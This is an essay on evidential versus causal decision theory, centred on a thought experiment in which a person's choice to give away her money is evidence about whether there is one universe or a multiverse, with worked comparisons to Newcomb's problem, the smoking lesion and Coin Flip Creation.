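# Physical and cosmological theories that influence the chooser: evidential and causal reasoning when a choice is evidence about the universe

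## The thought experiment and the two ways of valuing a choice

Decision theory is the study of how a person ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. A few of its problems concern choices that are evidence about the universe at large. Brains are physical, so a theory of physics or cosmology can have consequences for what people decide. A person may be slightly more likely to make a particular choice if the theory is true than if it is false. Her choice is then evidence about the theory, although it cannot make the theory true. New support for the theory is likewise weak evidence about what she will choose.

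Philosophers disagree about whether this evidence should affect her choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an act by how good one should expect the world to be, given that one performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) values an act by what one can expect it to cause, holding fixed whatever it cannot affect. In ordinary life the two theories nearly always agree, because acts that are evidence of good results mostly also cause them.

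Evidential and causal reasoning give different answers in the cosmology case, which comes from an online discussion of decision theory in February 2017. A person has learned from her research that there is either only one universe or a multiverse, but not which. She has also learned that the true cosmology slightly influences how her brain works, through differences in physics. She will probably give all her money to random strangers on the street if there is one universe, and most probably will not if there is a multiverse. Her decision has no effect on the number of universes. She badly wants there to be just one, perhaps because she thinks a multiverse would contain infinite suffering, and she cares about this more than she cares about her money. Should she give the money away?

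The case's inventor meant it as a counterexample to EDT, arguing in part that it is presumptuous to treat a handout as though the whole universe depended on it.

Two details of the thought experiment must change before we can calculate expected values. The original wording calls the influence "slight" but also says the chooser is likely to do one thing under one theory and the opposite under the other, which sounds like a fairly strong influence. The numbers below make it mild. The infinite suffering is a bigger problem. If a multiverse is infinitely bad, every act that leaves some chance of a multiverse has an expected value of minus infinity, so neither rule can rank giving and keeping. A large finite stake avoids this problem.

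### Correlation without influence

Two events correlate positively when they happen together more often than they would if they were unrelated. In symbols, P(A and B) is greater than P(A) × P(B). Sometimes one event causes the other. Often a third factor, called a common cause, influences both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this a principle in a book published in 1956, after his death. It says that if two events correlate and neither causes the other, we should look for an earlier common cause that accounts for the correlation.

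One of Reichenbach's examples is a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works it out in numbers. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and on one night in ten the restaurant serves them tainted food. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 on other nights, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. Both are ill on 7.3 percent of nights, compared with 2.9 percent if their illnesses were unrelated. Learning that the man is ill therefore raises the probability that the lady is ill from 17 percent to about 43 percent.

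Now suppose a test shows that the food is tainted. The lady's chance of illness is then 80 percent, whatever we learn about the man's health. The fact that the food is tainted therefore screens off the correlation between their illnesses. It is also true that giving the man a pill that kept him well would not protect the lady.

The cosmology case has a similar shape. Drawn as a graph, with arrows for influence, it looks like this:

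```
which theory is true  →  state of the brain  →  choice  →  money kept or lost
         ↓
number of universes, and how much suffering they hold
```

The true theory plays the same causal role as the tainted food. It shapes the chooser's brain and thereby her choice, and it also determines how many universes there are. Her choice has no effect on which theory is true.

The middle link matters because the brain state can screen off the theory from the choice. Suppose the relevant part of her brain has two possible states, open-handed and guarded. A single universe produces the open-handed state with probability 0.7, and a multiverse produces it with probability 0.3. An open-handed person gives with probability 0.75, and a guarded one with probability 0.25. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, and then learns that the chooser is open-handed, should put the probability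 of a single universe at 0.7. Learning whether she gave or kept her money should not change that probability, because the theory affects the choice only through the brain state, which is already known. The choice is still informative to someone who has not seen the brain state. The "tickle defence" of EDT depends on how much of her own state a person can notice while she deliberates.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

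Two older puzzles share the structure, and much of the argument about the cosmology case borrows from them.

The physicist William Newcomb devised the better-known thought experiment in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds £1,000 and an opaque one that holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. The night before, a predictor with an excellent record scanned her brain and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

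| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields £1,000 more than taking one, whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists say that taking both *dominates* taking one because it is better in every possible state of the world. Yet nearly everyone who takes one box gets £1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both gets £1,000. "One-boxers" and "two-boxers" have argued for more than fifty years without settling the question.

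The smoking lesion problem replaces Newcomb's predictor with a biological cause. In the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known, tobacco companies promoted the false idea that smoking was harmless and that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and the disease. The question is what a smoker should do in a world where this idea is true, which the philosopher Stern calls "Big Tobacco's Dream". She enjoys smoking a little and dreads cancer a great deal. Smoking will not give her cancer, but it is a sign that she has the lesion that will. Most people's first reaction is that she may as well smoke. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that this is a textbook case of what statisticians call confounding, in which a background factor produces an association between two things in a population. Sjölander treats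 the lesion problem as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more disputed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature of a Newcomb problem is that an inferior act correlates with a good state of the world that it does not promote. By that test, all three cases are Newcomb problems. Giving the money away, for example, leaves the chooser poorer whichever cosmology is true, but it correlates with the cosmology she hopes for.

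In other respects the cosmology case is closer to the lesion case, because no one in it predicts anything. A theory of the cosmos influences the chooser as a gene would, without modeling her reasoning and responding to it as Newcomb's predictor does. This difference matters a good deal to people who think one-boxing is sensible because the chooser is predicted.

The influence in the cosmology case could also be one that the chooser cannot detect until she has acted, since the case specifies only that it affects how her brain works. Newcomb's problem is similar, because the player has no separate sign of what the scan picked up. The lesion case may differ, because in the usual telling the lesion produces a craving, which a smoker can feel before she decides.

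In the cosmology case, the chooser must get her correlation from the physics itself, as a prediction that each theory makes about brains like hers. Newcomb's player can look up how earlier players fared, and a smoker can look up medical statistics, but nobody can compare givers in a single universe with givers in a multiverse, since everyone lives under whichever theory is true.

### The two formulas

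Under both rules, a person should maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use, and a more ordinary example shows why the question arises.

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, so she should not study. This reasoning is bad because her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 20 percent chance if she does not. It assigns a value of 1 to passing without fun, −8 to failing without fun, 5 to passing with fun and −2 to failing with fun. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 ×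 (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

So a person may weigh her options against one fixed set of probabilities only if the states of the world are independent of what she does. "Independent" can mean either that her act is no evidence about the state or that it has no influence on the state. Both meanings give the same answer in the student's case. Where they differ, the first leads to EDT and the second to CDT.

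Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state of the world, and *u*(*a*, *s*) for how good it is to have done *a* in state *s*. EDT values an act by

EDT(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that the person performs the act. CDT values it by

CDT(*a*) = the sum, over all states *s* that the act cannot affect, of P(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*)

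where P(*s*) is the plain probability of the state, the same for every act. Each state in this second sum has to be detailed enough to settle, together with the act, everything the person cares about. David Lewis, who gave CDT one of its standard formulations in 1981, took the states to be complete hypotheses about how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. That is how CDT handles the student: her states are hypotheses such as "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't", which studying does not alter.

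Causal theorists also write the same idea by replacing P(*s* | *a*) with the probability of *s* on the *supposition* that she does *a*. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference between supposing something and learning it with the hypothesis that Germany had a working nuclear weapon in 1944. Someone who asks what would have happened in that case will probably conclude that Hitler would have used it. Someone who comes to believe that Germany really did have one knows that no German bomb fell, so she will infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented its use. In EDT, one treats a possible act as news to fit in with everything else one believes, whereas in CDT, one supposes the act and works out what would happen if one did it. In Sjölander's version, which uses the notation of causal statistics, EDT compares average utility among the people who in fact smoke with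 average utility among those who don't, while CDT compares what the average would be if everyone smoked with what it would be if no one did.

When an act cannot affect a state, such as the contents of a box filled last night, supposing that one performs the act does not change the state's probability, and the two ways of writing CDT agree.

In Newcomb's problem, if the player is 95 percent confident in the predictor, EDT values taking one box at 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000 and taking both at 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box. A follower of CDT uses the same probability for the million whether taking one box or both, so taking both comes out exactly £1,000 ahead, whatever that probability is. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that some of EDT's rivals also recommend taking one box, including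 functional decision theory, a more recent proposal in which the chooser asks what output their decision procedure should have.

The smoking lesion follows the same pattern. Let smoking without cancer be worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10, and let the probability of cancer be 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. EDT values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so someone who follows it gives up a harmless pleasure. CDT values smoking 1 higher than abstaining, however likely cancer is.

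### The cosmology case in numbers

Let the chooser begin with a probability of 1/2 for each theory. Let the probability that she gives her money away be 0.6 if there is one universe and 0.4 if there is a multiverse. To her, a single universe is worth 20 units more than a multiverse, and giving costs her 1 unit, after allowing for whatever pleasure she takes in the strangers' good luck. Setting the value of a multiverse in which she keeps her money at zero, the four possible outcomes are:

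| | One universe | Multiverse |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 19 | −1 |
| Keep | 20 | 0 |

Keeping dominates giving, by 1 unit in each column.

EDT needs the probability of each theory given each act, and Bayes' theorem supplies it. She gives in a single universe with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and she gives in a multiverse with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her overall probability of giving is therefore 0.5, and

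P(one | give) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

P(one | keep) = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4

The two values under EDT are then

EDT(give) = 0.6 × 19 + 0.4 × (−1) = 11

EDT(keep) = 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 0 = 8

and under CDT, which leaves each theory at 1/2 for both acts,

CDT(give) = 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 × (−1) = 9

CDT(keep) = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10

A follower of EDT gives her money to strangers and a follower of CDT keeps it.

An onlooker can use the same numbers to forecast whether she will give. If a new observation raised the probability of a single universe from 0.5 to 0.9, the onlooker should raise their probability of her giving from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58.

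Under CDT, keeping is better by the 1 unit lost by giving, whatever the stake, the starting probabilities or the strength of the correlation. Under EDT, the advantage of giving is the stake multiplied by the gap between P(one | give) and P(one | keep), minus the 1 unit lost, which here is 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3. EDT therefore favours giving when the gap is above 0.05 for a stake of 20, or above 0.0005 for a stake of 2,000. This is why a "slight" influence can matter so much when the stakes are cosmic.

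The gap also shrinks as the chooser becomes surer which theory is true, because she has less left to learn from her act. If she starts at 0.9 for a single universe, the gap is about 0.07 and EDT still favours giving, by roughly half a unit. If she starts at 0.95, the gap is about 0.04 and followers of both rules keep their money.

There are four competing views of what she should do. On the causal view, she should keep her money, because giving it away cannot change which theory is true. On the evidential view, she should give it away, because a choice should be judged by everything it indicates. Defenders of EDT who rely on self-knowledge think she can keep the money and still follow EDT, because once she has noticed the desires and beliefs through which the theory influences her, her choice tells her nothing more about the theory. Proponents of the logical decision theories, which include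 timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, evaluate a choice by what follows if her decision procedure gives that output. On the usual reading, she should again keep the money, because the number of universes does not depend on the output.

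## The causal view: a choice cannot change which theory is true

A follower of CDT keeps her money in the cosmology case, and she can defend this choice without calculating expected values.

1. There is either one universe or a multiverse.
2. If there is one universe, keeping the money is better than giving it away (20 against 19).
3. If there is a multiverse, keeping is again better (0 against −1).
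4. Her choice does not affect which theory is true.
5. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and the choice between them does not affect which state obtains, it is irrational to choose the worse act.
6. So she should keep the money.

The argument does not rely on the formula for CDT, which a follower of EDT would reject from the start.

### Why dominance needs independence

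Without the premise that her choice does not affect the theory, she would be reasoning like the student who decided not to study. Spencer and Wells give a starker example in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist whom she has every reason to trust promises to protect her windshield if she pays him $10 and to smash it if she refuses. A new windshield costs $1,000. Whether or not the windshield ends up broken, she is better off not having paid. Refusing therefore dominates paying, but she should obviously pay.

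The mistake is to compare the two acts within a single state. Suppose she refuses to pay and comes back to a broken windshield. Comparing the acts within that state assumes that paying would have left her with a broken windshield and $10 less, but if she had paid, the windshield would have been intact. Acts should be judged by what they would lead to, and comparing them state by state does this correctly only if the state would have been the same whatever she did.

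The cosmology case passes that test. Suppose the chooser gives her money away in a multiverse. Had she kept it, she would still have been in a multiverse, and 1 unit better off. The same is true if she is in a single universe.

An evidentialist can accept the verdict about the extortionist and still reject the argument for keeping. Refusing to pay both causes a broken windshield and is evidence of one, so the example shows that dominance requires some kind of independence without showing which kind. If it requires probabilistic independence, the argument for keeping fails, because giving is evidence of a single universe.

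Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they reject premise 5 even in its causal form. They imagine a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. A predictor put the money in the box it expected the player not to choose. Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with the right hand earns $5 more than pressing it with the left. But the predictor is 90 percent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 percent reliable about left-handed ones, so a player who uses her right hand should expect 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while one who uses her left should expect $50. Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand.

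Their explanation is that a person can be guided by what would be best only if she can know both which act she will choose and that it is best. The button-presser can't know both, because once she is confident that she will press the white button with her right hand, she has reason to think the money is in the black box.

In the cosmology case, by contrast, keeping the money is still better than giving it once the chooser is certain that she will keep it. Her probability for a single universe falls to 0.4, so keeping is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 and giving is worth 0.4 × 19 − 0.6 × 1 = 7. She also knows that keeping would be 1 unit better under either theory. She can therefore replace premise 5 with a weaker principle, to which the button case is not a counterexample: you should choose an act if you can know that it would turn out best, even while knowing that you will choose it.

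### Dependency hypotheses and managing the news

The states in David Lewis's version of CDT are hypotheses about what depends causally on a person's act. He called them dependency hypotheses, and they explain why an act's value as evidence should drop out. The chooser in the cosmology case has to consider two of them:

- There is one universe whatever I do, and I would end up with 19 by giving and 20 by keeping.
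- There is a multiverse whatever I do, and I would end up with −1 by giving and 0 by keeping.

The chooser doesn't know which dependency hypothesis is true and can't influence which one is, because each hypothesis already includes all the influence she has. Causal decision theory (CDT) therefore weights each hypothesis by its unconditional probability.

Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, shows exactly where EDT departs from this. Let *K* stand for the factors that an act cannot influence and *C* for those that it can. The value of an act *a* under EDT is then

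EDT(*a*) = the sum, over all *K* and *C*, of P(*K* | *a*) × P(*C* | *K*, *a*) × *u*(*a*, *K*, *C*)

P(*C* | *K*, *a*) reflects what the act brings about, while P(*K* | *a*) reflects what it merely indicates. CDT replaces P(*K* | *a*) with P(*K*). In the cosmology case, EDT favours giving by 3 units, because the better news about the number of universes adds 4 and the lost money subtracts 1. A follower of CDT counts only the lost money.

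Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" and recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which a person acts to get good news about things she cannot control. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem fails to prove it, because other theories also recommend taking one box. The cosmology case is arguably a better illustration, because one-boxers who follow a logical decision theory can agree with Lewis about it.

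The complaint applies even when the correlation is weak. In Gallow's game-show version of Newcomb's problem, one door has a guaranteed $10,000 behind it, another has a possible $1,000,000, and bots predict the contestant's choice with only 51 percent reliability. EDT values leaving the $10,000 behind at $510,000 and opening both doors at $500,000. A follower of EDT therefore gives up $10,000 because of a forecast barely better than a coin toss, much as the chooser gives up her savings because of a slight influence on her brain.

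Gallow also thinks that orthodox CDT leaves out too much. An act can be evidence about how much good it would do, and Gallow proposes a revised theory that takes this evidence into account. The revision makes no difference to the chooser, because keeping is better than giving by the same 1 unit in both cosmologies, and her act could be evidence only of how good the universe already was.

### Cutting the arrow from brain to choice

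Some causal theorists express the same idea with the graphs that statisticians use to represent cause and effect. They treat a choice as an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. As Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains, to intervene on an act is to sever it from all its usual causes and force it to take a particular value. The effects of the act stay in place. In the cosmology case, the arrow from brain to choice disappears:

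```
which theory is true  →  state of the brain        choice  →  money kept or lost
         ↓                                           ↑
number of universes, and                        intervention
how much suffering they hold
```

The two brain states introduced earlier, open-handed and guarded, show what this does to the probabilities. Before she acts, each state has a probability of 1/2. A single universe has a probability of 0.7 if she is open-handed and 0.3 if she is guarded. Someone who learns that she gave should raise the probability that she is open-handed to 0.75. Someone who supposes an intervention should leave it at 0.5, because the intervention did not come from her brain state. Writing do(give) for the intervention, we get

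P(one | give) = 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6

P(one | do(give)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

The same calculation gives 0.5 for do(keep), so keeping scores 1 unit higher. EDT and CDT use the same facts about the brain and the cosmos here and differ only in how they weight the two brain states.

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* builds on this by treating the chooser's options as interventions to give or to keep, where an intervention is a separate cause of the act. The usual rules for causal graphs, which generalise Reichenbach's principle, then imply that her intervention is no evidence about the theory. So even if she applies EDT's formula to these interventions, she will conclude that she should keep her money.

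This works only if she doesn't already know what she will do. Suppose an oracle tells her that she will give. Either an open-handed brain or an intervention could now explain her giving, so learning that she intervened gives her less reason to think she is open-handed. Her intervention is then evidence about the theory again. Stern proposes a different way of updating for people with such evidence about their own choices.

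A more basic objection is that nothing in the story cuts the arrow from the theory to her choice. By stipulation, the theory influences what she chooses, and if her choice came from outside her brain, there would be no correlation to argue about. A causal theorist can answer that cutting the arrow is meant to work out what the choice would bring about, not to describe how she makes it. An engineer can likewise work out what opening a valve would do without modelling why anyone opened it. I think this answer succeeds, but it means that the graph is not an independent argument for CDT. It makes the causal question precise, and an evidentialist can still deny that a chooser should be asking that question.

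### The informed friend

Suppose the chooser has a friend who knows which theory is true and wants what is best for her. If there is one universe, the friend will tell her to keep her money, since she would be giving it up for nothing. If there is a multiverse, the friend will give her the same advice. She knows this in advance, so she can act on the advice without hearing it.

Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, defends the general principle behind this argument: if you would prefer one act to another given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer it now. People who violate the principle can make plans they will not carry out. Suppose the chooser follows EDT, registers a decision to give, and then learns which theory is true. Changing her mind is no longer evidence about anything she cares about, so she would pay a fee of up to 1 unit to get her money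 back. She may even pay the friend to stay silent.

The principle does fail if "prefer" means "would be gladder to learn". In the cosmology case, keeping is better news than giving within each cosmology, but giving is better news overall, 11 against 8. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Schwarz replies that it shows only that being good news differs from being worth choosing.

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, tries to refute the principle without assuming that they are the same. In an example that Schwarz adapts from Ahmed's book, a soldier can buy a suit of armour before a battle or spend the money on drink. The armour would greatly improve the soldier's chances of survival, so the soldier should clearly buy it. Ahmed argues that a better-informed adviser would nevertheless recommend the drink, because a time-traveller who knows whether the soldier will survive would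 consider the armour a waste of money in either case.

Schwarz does not find this persuasive. A soldier who hears that death is coming and decides against the armour should think it quite likely that the armour would have stopped the fatal blow. It is hard to be content with such a decision. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier will divide as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example does not advance the debate.

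The time-traveller also differs from the chooser's friend in reporting whether a soldier survives, which buying armour affects, whereas the friend reports a fact that no choice affects. A causal theorist can therefore keep the principle, even if Ahmed is right about the armour, by limiting it to facts that no choice affects. That limit will look arbitrary to someone who doubts that causal independence matters, so the example of the friend is unlikely to persuade a committed evidentialist.

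Another evidentialist reply is that no act is objectively best for the friend to recommend. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that EDT is incompatible with options having objective values. If options had objective values, it should always be permissible to choose one that you are certain has the highest value, and EDT sometimes forbids this. Ahmed and Spencer disagree about what to conclude, and Schwarz reports that Ahmed rejects objective rightness altogether. That reply is consistent, but it has a drawback. A woman who gives her money away in a single universe would have been better off keeping it, and Ahmed has to deny that this makes keeping it the right choice in any sense, even given all the facts.

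### What the causal view concedes

The chooser should become more confident that there is only one universe, which is the better news, if she finds herself giving, and less confident if she finds herself keeping her money. Gallow accepts that a person should sometimes be distressed to learn that she is choosing rationally. The chooser can consistently hope that she will turn out to be a giver while thinking that giving is a mistake.

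Causal theorists explain this by distinguishing between doing well because of your opportunities and doing well because of your decisions, as Wells does in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. One-boxers usually end up richer than two-boxers, but Spencer and Wells point out that one-boxers are usually choosing in a room with more than a million dollars, while two-boxers are usually choosing in a room with a thousand. Similarly, givers are more likely than keepers to be in a single universe, but every giver would still have been 1 unit better off keeping the money.

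This explanation is more convincing in the cosmology case than in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor's scan, even a follower of CDT has reason to turn herself into a one-boxer, because that would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The chooser in the cosmology case never has a similar opportunity, because making herself more generous, however early, would not cause her to live in a better universe.

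### What "does not affect" means for a law of nature

All of these arguments assume that the choice does not affect which theory is true. Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* presents a definition by the early causal theorists Allan Gibbard and William Harper that makes this assumption more exact. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one act exactly when it would hold given the other. The number of universes seems to be independent in this sense. Each theory only makes giving more or less likely, so she could give or keep under either one, and it is natural to think that there would have been just as many universes if she had chosen differently.

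This definition is harder to apply to deterministic laws. Suppose that the true laws, together with the state of the world long ago, entail that she keeps her money. If she had given it away, either the laws or the distant past would have been different. Pruss (2010), in *Causal decision theory and determinism*, points out that under determinism the true dependency hypothesis is incompatible, barring miracles, with one of a person's two options. Ahmed's bets on deterministic laws make this a practical problem because their payoffs depend on what the laws are.

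Causal theorists could follow Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, and judge an option by what happens in possible worlds that match ours in every fact the decision does not causally affect. But suppose the decision causally affects neither the laws nor the past, and together they rule out the chooser giving her money away. Then there is no possible world that matches ours in all those facts and in which she gives it away. This leaves open what a follower of CDT should hold fixed when she asks what would happen if she gave her money away.

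## The evidential view: a choice should be judged by everything it indicates

A follower of EDT does not need to decide what to hold fixed. In the cosmology case, she compares what she should expect the world to be like if she gives her money away with what she should expect if she keeps it. Giving has an expected value of 11 and keeping has an expected value of 8, so she gives.

She accepts that handing out money doesn't make universes vanish, that the true theory was true long before she was born, and that giving the money away causes nothing she wants. But she denies that these facts settle what she should do.

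She objects to the probability behind CDT's numbers. CDT values giving at 9 and keeping at 10, and both figures assume a probability of 1/2 for a single universe. She knows she will no longer hold that probability once she has chosen, whichever way she chooses. In the discussion of *Alien Implant Newcomb's Smoking Lesion*, an online parable about a device in the brain, a defender of EDT argues that using the fixed figure means pretending that your opinions would not change if you acted. A causal theorist can answer that 9 and 10 are not forecasts and serve only to compare the two acts.

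The deeper disagreement is about why causes matter to a chooser. Both sides agree that the student should study for her exam. According to the evidentialist, she should study because students who study mostly pass, and she wants to pass. The correlation exists because studying causes passing, but on this view correlations with other origins are just as good a reason to act. If choosing to give raises the chooser's own probability that there is a single universe, she has no reason to discount this because a common cause links the two.

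The philosopher Huw Price defends one-boxing differently. He told the New Statesman (2025) that causes are simply means to ends, so if taking one box gets you the million, it counts as a cause of the million. In the cosmology case, this might imply that giving is a weak cause of there being one universe. Most evidentialists want to avoid saying that, and they can still give without calling it a cause.

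### What causal knowledge adds

Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) gives the fullest defence of this position. Most philosophers think a rational person must know what her acts would cause. Ahmed treats this as a demand beyond knowing what her acts indicate, and asks whether meeting it helps anyone choose better. If EDT gives equally good advice without causal information, we should prefer it as the simpler theory.

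This puts pressure on causal theorists to find realistic cases in which EDT goes wrong. Ahmed thinks that the medical ones fail, because a real smoker would know about her own craving. The two rules do conflict in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob sit strapped to chairs, facing away from each other, each with $1,000 within reach. Each will receive $1 million if and only if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Alice can't influence Bob, so CDT tells her to take the money. But she may think that Bob is somewhat like her. If *p* is the probability that he does whatever she does, EDT tells her to leave the money when

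*p* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which is true when *p* is above 50.05 percent. Very little resemblance is enough. People often treat their own preferences as a guide to other people's, and Ahmed argues that this need not be irrational.

So the conflict also arises outside stories about perfect predictors, but it doesn't follow that Alice should leave the money. A committed two-boxer will take it for the same reason they take both boxes. Simplicity can't settle this either, because it favours EDT only if EDT's advice is at least as good as CDT's, which is the point in dispute. Ahmed therefore needs cases where even causal theorists should be unhappy with CDT's advice. The bets on deterministic laws and on the past are meant to be such cases.

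### The Coin Flip Creation problem

Someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may still think that the smoker should smoke and that the chooser should keep her money. In *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Treutlein (2017) tries to win over people who combine these views.

Omega, an imaginary being that predicts flawlessly and never lies, offers you Newcomb's two boxes and tells you that it made you and flipped a coin when it did. If the coin landed heads, Omega built you to take only the opaque box when you faced this problem, and put $1 million in that box. If it landed tails, Omega built you to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. You don't know how Omega did this. It may have installed a whole decision theory, or added one hard-coded rule to a messy human brain. Do you take one box or two?

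Treutlein would take one box. Anyone who does so learns that the coin landed heads and collects the million, while anyone who takes both learns that it landed tails and collects $1,000. EDT would still favor taking one box if Omega succeeded only 90 percent of the time, since it would value taking one at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000.

Omega does not base the contents of the box on any study of the player. The coin lands first, and both the choice and the contents of the box follow from it:

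```
coin  →  how you are built  →  choice  →  $1,000 taken or left
  ↓
money in the opaque box
```

The coin case becomes the smoking lesion problem if we replace the coin with a lesion, taking both boxes with smoking, and the empty box with cancer. It becomes the cosmology case if we replace the coin with a theory of physics. Anyone who feels that one box is the winning choice in the coin case, but would smoke or keep her money in the others, has to find a relevant difference between the cases.

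Treutlein adapted the problem from one by Caspar Oesterheld, in which Omega looks at a gene that correlates with one-boxing. Oesterheld's version leaves unclear how the gene correlates with the choice. In Treutlein's version, the coin affects how the player decides, not just her desires, which she might notice.

Some evidentialists hold this view without relying on the new case. A commenter on *The Smoking Lesion*, a post that presents the lesion as a problem for EDT, accepts that one should not smoke, and adds that abstaining lowers the chance of cancer in the same sense that taking one box raises the chance of the million. The blogger Scott Alexander reasons similarly about predestination, saying he would choose to be virtuous if every virtuous Calvinist in history had gone to heaven and every sinful one had not.

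In a second version of Coin Flip Creation, Omega flips the coin and builds you as before, but then simulates your decision and fills the box according to the simulation. The coin still fixes your choice, so each choice comes with the same payoff as before. Treutlein suspects that followers of logical decision theories would take both boxes in the first version and one in the second, and finds it odd that the best choice should change when the correlation does not. The simulation makes no difference to an evidentialist, or to a causal theorist, who takes both boxes in each version.

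Many people respond to the problem by saying that a person whom Omega built to take one box has no choice. An earlier puzzle, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All*, in which a gene fixes which of two buttons you press, met with the same objection. Treutlein replies that physics determines everyone's choices, and that knowing this helps nobody decide. The player in Newcomb's problem is in the same position. Treutlein adds that if the future is as fixed as the past, a chooser can only find out which past and which future are real, so treating a choice as settling the past is no stranger than treating it as settling the future. One commenter answered that a thermostat affects the future deterministically but does not affect the past. That seems right, because determinism alone does not remove the difference between causing something and indicating it, though it may make the difference seem less important.

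Another commenter distrusted the problem because Omega could not put every kind of agent in it. For instance, someone who always takes one box could never be the person Omega creates after tails. The cosmology case avoids this difficulty because the theory only slightly influences the choice, and a person can give or keep her money under either theory. It also lacks the certainty that makes one box attractive in Treutlein's story, since someone who gives still has a 40 percent chance of living in a multiverse.

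Treutlein also considers what happens if Omega uses a quantum coin and every outcome occurs in some world. A person who cares only about her own fortune should still take one box, because she can then conclude that she is in a heads world. A person who cares equally about all the versions of herself has no reason to prefer either choice, because half of them will be rich whatever she does. An act has evidential value only when it is evidence about something the agent cares about. In the cosmology case, the chooser cares how many universes there are, and her act is evidence about their number.

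### Who ends up better off

Evidentialists often point out that one-boxers mostly end up richer than two-boxers, and that everyone can predict this. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. In the cosmology case, the corresponding claim is that givers live in better universes than keepers on average, by 11 to 8.

Causal theorists reply that the givers owe their success to the universe they happened to be in, not to a wise choice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a causalist's review of a rival theory, grants that one-boxers end up richer but still calls their choice irrational. Wells goes further and argues that, in a new problem, a sound version of the argument counts against EDT. In a paper on Newcomb problems involving time travel, Bourne and Caddick Bourne are more even-handed. They conclude that whichever way you choose, your decision theory may cost you riches that followers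 of another theory obtain. If so, neither side can treat wealth as a neutral test.

The argument from average returns is weaker still in the cosmology case, because the same theory is true for everyone who faces the choice. Suppose a thousand people face it. If there is a single universe, about 600 give and end up with 19, and about 400 keep their money and end up with 20. If there is a multiverse, about 400 give and end up with −1, and about 600 keep their money and end up with 0. Under either theory, those who keep their money end up with 1 more than those who give. To get averages of 11 and 8, the evidentialist has to pool people from both cosmologies, only one of which is real, and weight them by her own probabilities. That calculation is EDT's own formula, so it cannot independently support EDT.

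Coin Flip Creation avoids this problem because Omega can flip a separate coin for each person. A commenter on Treutlein's post used such a group to object to the argument. Three teachers raise orphans, one teaching causal decision theory, one evidential and one logical. Omega flips six coins, gets three heads and three tails, and gives each teacher one child of each kind. The evidentialist's pupils both try to take one box. One succeeds and gets the million, while the other finds that she has somehow taken both and gets $1,000. The causal theorist's pupils both try to take two boxes, but one of them somehow takes only one and gets the million.

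The children who took one box have $1 million each, and those who took both have $1,000 each. But if we group the children by teacher, every pair averages $500,500. The commenter concludes that EDT deserves no credit for the success of the children whose coins landed heads.

Treutlein objects to the gap between what the children try to do and what they do. If a teacher can change how a child decides, the coin no longer fixes the choice and the correlation vanishes. If the coin does fix the choice, a child built to take both boxes will find the evidentialist unconvincing and take both willingly.

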